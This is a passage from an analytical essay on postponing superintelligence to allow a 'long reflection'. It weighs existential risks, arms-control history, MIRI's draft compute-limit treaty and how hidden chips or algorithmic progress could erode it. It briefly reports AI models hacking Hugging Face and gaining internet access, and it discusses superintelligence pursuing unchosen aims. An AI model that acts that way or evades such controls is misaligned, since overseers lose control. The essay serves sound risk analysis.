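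Survivorship bias might make these limits too low. Only a species that has lasted long enough to invent science can date its own fossils, so perhaps any scientists would find a long past behind them, however dangerous their world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models. In the simplest, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually quickly, so they would find a short past. The limits fail only if species can hardly ever develop science early. The researchers find that hard to believe, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

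The bound covers only extinction, but a disaster could end a long reflection without killing everyone. By one estimate, an eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens about once every 17,000 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is about 44%, though an older estimate makes such eruptions far rarer. Humans survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and would probably survive another. It is much less clear whether a worldwide agreement not to build superintelligence would last through a few years of failed harvests.

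Humanity's long survival is also no evidence about dangers that our ancestors never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit on natural risk.

### Thorstad's challenge

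Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall. They believe humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", and will be fairly safe if it gets through. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they are justified in expecting risk to fall. They think risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

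Thorstad is mainly arguing about the value of preventing catastrophes. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life, so saving it is worth less than people suppose. Persistent risk is a worse problem for the long reflection, which can't be done at all without lasting safety.

The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should do everything possible to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have the same 64% chance of surviving two centuries, but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. A reflection of that length would almost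 certainly not be finished unless people first made the world safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect safety. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls. In their basic model:

Annual risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. The risk can fall without anyone becoming poorer if β is larger than α. For humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely, each doubling of consumption must also add less to people's wellbeing than the doubling before it.

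Thorstad had criticised an earlier version by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when the people who worry most are worried about technology. That objection doesn't apply to the later model, but another still does: the argument assumes good policy. Every country benefits when one pays for safety, so each would rather leave it to the others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise acknowledges that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from ever falling.

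The model offers limited reassurance about a long reflection because it assumes that technology grows forever. With the figures that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as an illustration, technology grows by 2% a year, the annual risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. But growth at that rate can't continue for thousands of years on one planet. If it stopped after 500 years, the annual risk would stay at roughly one in 5,000, and humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be little better than one in ten.

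Countries may also build dangerous weapons to avoid being conquered, however rich they are, as a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's early draft, pointed out. Greater unity therefore looks more promising than greater wealth. Thorstad is sceptical about unity too, because some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. A united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. I think he has counted less than half of the benefit, because countries that no longer feared one another would also lose their main reason for building the weapons.

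The long reflection could not rely on two more dramatic routes to safety, having advanced AI manage existential risks for humanity and settling space, because it would postpone both. Thorstad sets the first aside in a footnote. Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* by turning to the second. People spread across many worlds would be harder to wipe out, but those who stayed near the Sun until they had finished thinking would get little of that protection.

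Still, Thorstad gives reasons for doubt but doesn't prove that the risk will stay high. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the annual risk will settle at one in 550 or at one in a million. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then just under 50%, because it almost certainly survives in the second case. Using the average risk, about one in 1,100, would wrongly put that chance at about one in 9,000. Even a one-in-ten chance of lasting safety makes survival far more likely than the average risk suggests.

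### Stopping in a dangerous place

If today's level of technology is dangerous, staying at that level is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who has to keep going to the top because staying still means tiring and falling.

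Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose the annual risk is 0.2% and would stay there if technology stopped advancing. If technology kept advancing, the risk would double to 0.4% for a century and then drop to one in a million. Stopping would look safer for the first 200 years. Over 10,000 years, however, humanity would have a 66% chance of survival if it carried on and about a one in 500 million chance if it stopped. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that once any risky technology exists, the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

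The figures assume that the risk stays constant when technology stops advancing. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft objected that it would drop during a halt of 1,000 years, because no new dangerous technologies would arrive. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought that stopping might be better if most of the danger still lies ahead, with humanity near the foot of a very high "risk mountain". If the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, the speed of development makes no difference to the overall risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is the safest path.

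Ord doesn't want to stop all technology, though, and the economists' result doesn't cover halting only some technologies. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while everything else speeds up, and the acceleration makes catastrophe certain where a long future had been possible. By the same reasoning, people could gain by holding back dangerous technologies while safety measures catch up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. A selective halt also needn't stall the economy. In July 2026 Rodriguez and Cox presented a plan to slow AI down that would still leave "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

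So the case against stagnation is a weak argument against postponing superintelligence while people keep improving vaccines and other defences. It is stronger when the postponed technology is also the remedy. If only superintelligence could reliably stop engineered plagues, postponing it would leave people exposed to them for longer. What people do during a pause also matters. In the model of pausing AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the effect of each month's pause on total risk depends on the share of work that goes into safety during that time.

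A moratorium can also create a state risk. Ord favours one on superintelligence, but in his July 2026 conversation with Wiblin he recognised that it could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race as soon as it lifted. He thought the moratorium might equally become normal and easier to keep. Which of these happens matters a great deal over 10,000 years. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody would break the moratorium, a breach would probably occur within 700 years. If 1 breach in 10 ended in catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the allowance for all dangers together.

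## Holding down each danger with treaties, monitoring and defences

People who postpone superintelligence can't use it to protect themselves, so they have to control every other danger with tools they already have or can safely invent. They also have to stop anyone from building superintelligence. No single method covers all of this, because satellites can count missile silos but can't detect viruses, and treaties can't prevent volcanic eruptions.

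### Nuclear war

In a nuclear war, hunger would probably kill more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and harvests would fail for years. Climate modellers have estimated that a full war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Some people would probably survive even that, so nobody knows how likely such a war is to cause an existential catastrophe.

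The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from some 70,000 in 1986. If the nuclear powers kept far fewer, a war would still be horrific, but the survivors would have a better chance of rebuilding. Modellers disagree about how far arsenals would need to shrink, because they disagree about how much soot from the fires would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Governments can also make an accidental war less likely, for example by taking missiles off alert so that leaders have hours rather than minutes to check a warning. A safe system wouldn't depend on individuals like the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, each of whom *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) credits with preventing a full nuclear exchange.

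New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limits for a time, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

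In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. This is better than a quarrel, but it doesn't limit any country's missiles.

Inspectors already know how to check such limits for large objects. Under an earlier treaty, START I, the Americans cut up hundreds of B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open where satellites could photograph them. Ord likes this example because nobody would have thought of it in the first week of negotiations. Small objects are harder to check. The world has roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms, so inspectors who accounted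 for 99.9% of the stock would still be missing enough for about 90 such bombs. A gap that size matters little while the great powers have thousands of warheads each, but it would matter a great deal if they had only ten each.

The plutonium will also outlast any treaty. About three-quarters of it will still be available in 10,000 years unless people use it up in reactors or bury it where nobody can dig it out. Weapons-grade uranium is easier to get rid of because people can dilute it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia turned 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations.

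Nielsen points out that 81 years have passed since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and asks whether people can manage another thousand. The record is weak evidence that they can. If the annual chance of nuclear war had been 1 in 35, humanity would still have had about one chance in ten of getting through those 81 years without one. Even at 1 in 1,000, people could expect to fight about ten nuclear wars in 10,000 years. A long reflection therefore requires both lower odds of war and arsenals small enough that humanity could recover from several nuclear wars.

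### Engineered pandemics

Killing all its hosts gives a natural disease no advantage, and the worst plagues in history left most people alive. Somebody who designed a disease as a weapon could try to make it worse than anything in nature, or release several at once. Extinction would still be difficult to cause, because the disease would have to reach islands, ships and remote villages. But a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations and farms could make a society collapse even if most of its members survived the disease.

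Inspections work much less well for biological weapons than for missiles, because a vaccine factory and a weapons laboratory use much of the same equipment, and a dangerous sample fits in a pocket. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on a weapons programme.

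Scientists order custom DNA by post, which gives suppliers a chance to check for dangerous orders. Since 2009 the largest suppliers have compared orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checked who the customers are. Most countries don't require this screening, so a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it. In 2024 the US government told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule.

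Screening software also has to be updated as biology advances. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Safeguards inside AI models can fail too. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of genomes. But it released the model openly, so Nielsen thinks others could easily undo this by training it further. He argues that any deep understanding of biology can help people do harm as well as good, and he would rather strengthen the world's defences than rely on safeguards in the models.

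Defence begins with noticing an outbreak. HIV spread for about sixty years before doctors identified AIDS in 1981, because infected people felt well for so long. A laboratory that sequences the genetic material in sewage can detect a pathogen before anyone falls ill. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught it, rather than one in 1,000, gives people ten extra days. They could use that time to hand out reusable respirators, which protect much better than surgical masks and can be stored for years.

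Cleaner indoor air would slow the spread even of a disease that nobody had noticed. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps stopped 70% of those infections, each person would infect 0.9 others and the outbreak would die out. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, on which Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. People build houses that burn more slowly and fit alarms, rather than trying to invent a match that can't burn down a house. He also repeats an observation, which he calls slightly tongue-in-cheek, that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much per square foot as property in San Francisco. Rich countries could therefore secure many of their buildings if pandemics became frequent enough to frighten people.

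International cooperation is moving slowly. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, under which countries would share samples of new germs and drug companies would set aside part of their vaccines in return. The members left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they had to agree on before any country could ratify the agreement. It takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

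Scientists have had more success in opposing mirror life. Mirror bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in every known organism. Immune systems recognise germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build such cells, asked their colleagues not to try. Mirror bacteria were still at least about ten years away. No company depended on the technology and no army had it, so researchers would lose very little by giving it up.

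Of these measures, air filtration looks the most likely to last for centuries. Screening and bans work only while nearly everyone complies, but filters remove germs even if the people who made the germs ignored the rules. People would still have to keep paying for the filters through long periods without an outbreak.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and food

Asteroids are the one danger that people have already greatly reduced, and they did it by searching the sky. An asteroid about ten kilometres wide killed off most of the dinosaurs. Astronomers have now found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit us in the next century. They have found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. One that size could destroy a region but not humanity. In 2005 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020.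 NASA now plans to launch a telescope for this search in 2027.

In 2022 NASA showed that it could move an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into a small one called Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A comet from the outer solar system is a harder target, because astronomers might have only a year or so of warning. They can't predict most orbits for much more than a century, so a society that lasted 10,000 years would have to redo its survey of asteroids about a hundred times. Carl Sagan feared that the ability to push asteroids away would also let someone push one towards the Earth, and thought this might be the greater risk. A reflecting society would do better to keep good telescopes and well-tested deflector designs than a fleet ready to launch.

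Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, so preparing for one means making sure there is enough food. In 1816, after Tambora erupted in Indonesia, New England had frost in June and crops failed across much of Europe. An eruption many times larger could ruin harvests around the world for several years, and the world's grain stores hold less than four months' supply.

The grain that people don't eat directly is a larger reserve. They eat a little under half of all grain themselves, and most of the rest goes to animals, fuel and industry. If the harvest halved, what remained could just about feed everyone, but only if farmers slaughtered most of their livestock and countries with food kept selling it. Dozens of governments restricted exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, even though harvests were fairly normal. A treaty to keep trade open in a famine might save more lives than another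 month of stored wheat. Researchers also study foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

All of this would also help after a nuclear war or an unexpected disaster. But it would be hard to stay ready, because a very large eruption might not come for 10,000 years, and 400 generations might have to practise for an emergency they never see.

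### A warmer climate

Climate change is more likely to weaken a civilisation than to destroy it. In 2025, the United Nations expected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, and the true figure could be much higher. Heat and failed harvests could lead countries to go to war or leave agreements, including an agreement not to build superintelligence. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and the United States left it for the second time in January 2026. Countries mostly report their own emissions, though satellites can now detect large methane leaks.

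Most climate plans stop at 2100, when a long reflection would have only just begun. Between 15% and 40% of the carbon dioxide that people emit this century will still be in the air after 1,000 years. Even if warming stops at 2°C, the sea will rise by two to six metres over the next 2,000 years. A society with that much time can move its ports inland, breed crops for hotter summers and draw carbon out of the air. It will also have plenty of warning, because the sea will rise slowly.

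Some remedies would make such a society more fragile. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and cool the planet within a year or two, but the particles fall out just as quickly. If a war grounded the aircraft after a century of spraying, most of the postponed warming would arrive within a decade or two, when people were least able to cope. Removing carbon is slower and more expensive, but its effect lasts. MacAskill also wants people to leave the easily mined coal in the ground, because the survivors of a collapse might need it to industrialise again.

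### How a halt on superintelligence would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They fear that a superintelligence trained as AI systems are now would pursue aims that nobody chose, a danger MIRI has warned about for two decades. Developers train a system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can reliably read its goals from the numbers. Such a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing another aim.

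They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, other countries would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the two countries would lead the agreement together and press all the others to join.

The draft limits the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

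| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and can pause it |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would have banned it. Under the draft, people could keep using the models they already had.

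To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored data centres. To find older chips, they would use sales records, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows.

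The limit of 16 chips makes sense because it lets a university have a small cluster without being able to break the treaty quickly. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring level of 10^22 operations in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

Inside the monitored data centres, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. They might also slow the connections between chips, since large training runs need very fast connections. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of the larger permitted runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas chips that prove their location would need more technical work. Ord suggests that the two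 countries could also destroy equal numbers of chips, as was once done with bombers.

Other kinds of AI agreement would be harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because no army wants foreigners inspecting its drones. A halt can avoid most of this problem, since drones use AI that was trained elsewhere.

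### Why a fixed limit wears away

A limit of 10^24 operations is only as strict as the algorithms of the day make it. As researchers find better methods, they can train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year:

Operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ 3^t

After ten years, reaching a given level of ability would take about 59,000 times fewer operations. The limit on chips would weaken even sooner. After two and a half years of such progress, one H100 could do what sixteen do today. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so within five years an ordinary home computer could also do what sixteen H100s do today. If each dollar also bought a third more computing every year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand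 dollars in ten years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the computing needed fell predictably, a treaty could keep up by lowering its limits on a timetable, but a jump might come without warning.

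The draft lets a technical body lower the limits, subject to a veto by the American and Chinese members of its council. Eventually the limits would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research as well, including work on better general-purpose algorithms, more efficient AI chips and ways of training one model across many scattered computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used no new methods.

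Restricting research might work for a few decades, but a long reflection would have to stop progress almost completely. If the restrictions slowed progress from a factor of three a year to 1% a year, the computing needed would fall by a factor of only 2.7 in a century, but by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 years. The people who know how to do the research would also change. Today's tens of thousands of specialists are easy enough to list, but a curious student in 2700 might rediscover what they knew from old textbooks.

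Progress may eventually stop by itself, but perhaps not soon enough. By one common rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. A thirty-year-old has therefore used about 10^24 operations to learn everything they know, which is the level at which the draft bans training. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and it leaves out evolution, which had shaped much of the brain's ability before birth. But it gives no reason to think that only huge data centres can ever produce a mind as capable as ours. The draft is a good way to gain time, "potentially decades" according to its drafters. Over centuries, people would have to freeze both chips and algorithms, or else find a reason for everyone not to want to use them.

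### Plan A and the trouble with standing still

The best-known alternative aims for about a decade. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its planners, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026).

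*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who helped write the plan, describes how it works. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and put them in data centres that each side can audit. They raise a shared limit on AI's abilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts, which then spend roughly ten years working on how to make superintelligence safe. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo estimated that the equipment for checking compliance would cost less than ten billion dollars at first, and then up to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. His group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

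The missing 1.5% matters because a secret Chinese project could hide about 1.5 million H100s' worth of chips, according to the planners' median estimate before allowing for the chance of detection. At the speed assumed above, and if they could all work together, those chips would reach MIRI's banned level of 10^24 operations in about half an hour.

Plan A can tolerate a secret project with 1.5% of the chips because the open projects keep advancing. The secret project falls further behind them each year, and the planners think it would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In a long reflection, the open projects would stop advancing, and the secret one would have as much time as it needed to catch up. A halt lasting centuries therefore needs a much more complete count of the chips than Plan A does. The passage of time would help a little, since hidden chips wear out within years and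 replacing them would require a secret factory.

*Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons for finishing within a few decades. START I and New START lasted for years before lapsing, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and stopping them completely might require measures that look authoritarian. The writer also thinks that nuclear war and pandemics become the larger worry if people delay AI for too long. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty alone could protect a long reflection. But if making superintelligence safe proved harder than the planners hope, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely, and its planners would then face the same problem as Ord.

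Kokotajlo also worries that if countries kept building data centres during the pause and then started racing, they would have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under Plan A, countries would destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. It would be safer not to build them during a longer halt.

### What governments and companies have done so far

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three, including Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion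 draft, comes closest to halting AI development, because it would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three would be American laws, so a Chinese company could ignore them.

OpenAI has paused some of its training for short periods. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that after one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had paused training on the models involved. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also paused training on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can now halt a model's output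 within 35 seconds of an order.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is frightened, even with rivals close behind. We can learn much less from them about a long halt, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and nobody expected it to give anything up permanently.

Ord proposes developing narrower, safer tools, such as theorem provers, instead of superintelligence. MIRI's draft leaves room for these, since it permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at the level of mid-2026, it would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that advocates of a pause describe such a future in detail, including the cures and prosperity that existing models could still bring, so that stopping sounds less like giving up.

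But narrow tools aren't always safe. An AI model that can only design viruses could still help someone start a pandemic. Narrow and general systems also run on the same chips and learn by similar methods, so inspectors would have to check both how much computing went into each new system and what it could do.

### Stopping now or stopping later

Some people would rather stop AI development at human level, partly so that AI can help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) thinks this would be harder than stopping now. By then AI would be so valuable that companies would fight any halt. AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up research on more powerful AI, perhaps enough that someone could continue it secretly in a garage. And large numbers of cheap artificial workers might have changed the world so much that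 no plan made in 2026 would still apply.

Scher and colleagues add a technical reason to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, people only have to control training. Afterwards, they also have to control every computer that could run a copy, and anyone can copy a model in minutes. More chips will be in more places by then, and some governments may have built secret data centres.

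Dickens gives one argument on the other side, which is that if AI takes people's jobs, they may dislike it enough to overcome the companies. Ord similarly expects governments to take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing systems. Countries may therefore become more willing to agree to a halt as it becomes harder to enforce. The sensible response is to prepare the inspections and count the chips now, which countries can do before they agree to stop anything.

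*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports the views of antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who doubts that a halt on training could last more than three or four years, whenever it began. Secret AI is useful every day, whereas a secret nuclear weapon does its owner little good until rivals know about it. Any serious threat of regulation would also push chips onto the black market. The estimate of three or four years comes from a casual conversation, not a calculation. The comparison with nuclear weapons is a better argument. Diplomats tend to accept that a treaty will limit cheating without ending it. That is tolerable when a cheat gains a few extra missiles, but one successful cheat might be decisive if it produced superintelligence.

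### Dangers nobody has thought of

In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to explode with the force of six million tonnes of TNT. It exploded with the force of fifteen million, because it contained a form of lithium that they had wrongly thought would do nothing. Nielsen tells the story because these were outstanding scientists who had thought hard about the bomb. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a hydrogen bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, and he is glad that the mistake was not in that calculation.

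Bostrom suggested in 2019 that there might be a technology so destructive and so easy to make that it would ruin any civilisation that discovered it, unless the civilisation was very well prepared. Nuclear weapons came fairly close. Nielsen reports that at least two people outside any weapons programme have drawn up plausible designs for a nuclear bomb. Such bombs stay out of private hands because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get. If bombs could have been made from sand instead, inspections could not have protected us.

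Some defences work against many dangers at once, including weapons that no treaty can ban because nobody has imagined them yet. Food stores help after anything that darkens the sky, and clean air helps against any airborne germ. People could also keep well-supplied refuges in remote places, and test a new technology on a small scale before spreading it across the world. Postponing superintelligence would also give them time. Every threat that Nielsen describes came from humans, whom he calls "a very slow-moving species", and a superintelligence might uncover new ones ten or a hundred times faster. He doubts that defences would speed up as much, since they often depend on institutions that change slowly.

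He also explains why companies are unlikely to pay for most of this. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in fifty years, because passengers notice crashes and avoid the airlines that have them. Customers put much less pressure on a company whose product may harm strangers decades later. Someone else, usually a government, has to pay for protection against such harm in every generation.

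### Which measures have lasted

| Measure | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|
| State grain stores in China | About 2,000 years, with long gaps |
| Quarantine for ships and travellers | About 650 years |
| No use of nuclear weapons in war | 81 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 56 years; North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 years, with a huge secret violation by the Soviet Union |
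| US–Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles | 31 years |
| New START | 15 years |
| Nuclear deal with Iran | About two years before the United States left |
| OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | Two weeks or less |

The two oldest examples were useful even in ordinary times. Chinese officials bought grain when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive, which steadied prices and prevented riots even when there was no famine. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377, which protected the city whether or not its neighbours did the same. Treaties between rivals have lasted for decades at best, because each side keeps asking whether it would do better without them. A halt on superintelligence would also be a treaty between rivals, and each side would have much more to gain by breaking it.

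The third row is harder to explain. No treaty forbids the nuclear powers to use their weapons, and they have several times fought countries that had none. Some lost and still didn't use the bomb. Fear of retaliation can't be the whole reason. Part of it seems to be that most people, including most leaders, came to think of using the bomb as something one doesn't do.

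## Enforcing restraint without fixing the future in advance

A taboo has helped keep nuclear weapons unused, but a leader who broke it would also gain little and might start a war. By contrast, a country that ended a long reflection by settling the stars first might gain most of the reachable universe. People would need very strong enforcement to stop such a country, and that enforcement might be as hard to undo as settling the stars.

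### The prize for going first

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country with a brief technological lead could use the solar system's resources to outgrow all the others without fighting them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a lead could widen quickly if the country built self-replicating probes, which are robotic spacecraft that mine local material and build copies of themselves. Nobody can make one yet, but if the country's probes doubled in number every month, a rival that started a year later and grew at the same rate would have one probe for every 4,096 of the leader's. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* wondered whether space adds anything to the lead that very fast growth on Earth would already give. It probably does, because asteroids, unlike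 land on Earth, have no owners to defend them.

The lead could become permanent once probes left for other stars. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody could catch them. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will eventually become permanently unreachable, and whoever settled one of those in time would be safe from pursuit.

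*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) works out who would win if two groups raced to claim the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places with more energy behind them. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, because the richer one could copy any visible attempt to concentrate on a few targets.

A head start is worth less than it seems, because later probes may be faster:

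Travel time in years = distance in light-years ÷ speed as a fraction of the speed of light

A probe bound for a galaxy a billion light-years away would take 1.25 billion years at 80% of the speed of light. At 81% it would arrive about 15 million years sooner, so it would be worth waiting 1,000 years for the faster engine. For a star ten light-years away, the same improvement would save only eight weeks. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might therefore wait until their technology could get no better, and then the richer one would win. A weaker country that was falling further behind would be the most tempted to launch early and in secret.

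A launch near the Earth would be hard to keep secret. Even the 30-gram payload in one design that Sandberg considers would, at 80% of the speed of light, carry as much energy as 430,000 tonnes of TNT, or nearly thirty Hiroshima bombs. Inspectors could look for the enormous power supply beforehand, but they could do almost nothing after the launch.

These results assume that settlers can keep whatever they claim, because they could destroy it rather than let an invader have it. If latecomers could evict them, going first would matter much less. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain a comparable lead much sooner and without leaving Earth.

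### How fear of a breach could cause one

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that breaking the restraint could be selfishly rational, just as it may have been rational for the Allies to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could. He adds that the more people expect a breach, the more attractive it becomes to be the one who commits it.

Suppose a government values a completed reflection, followed by a shared future, at 80 points. Losing the race is worth 10 points to it, and breaking out now is worth 60, after allowing for the chance of failure. If p is the chance that somebody else breaks out first, then:

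Value of waiting = 80 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 80 − 70p

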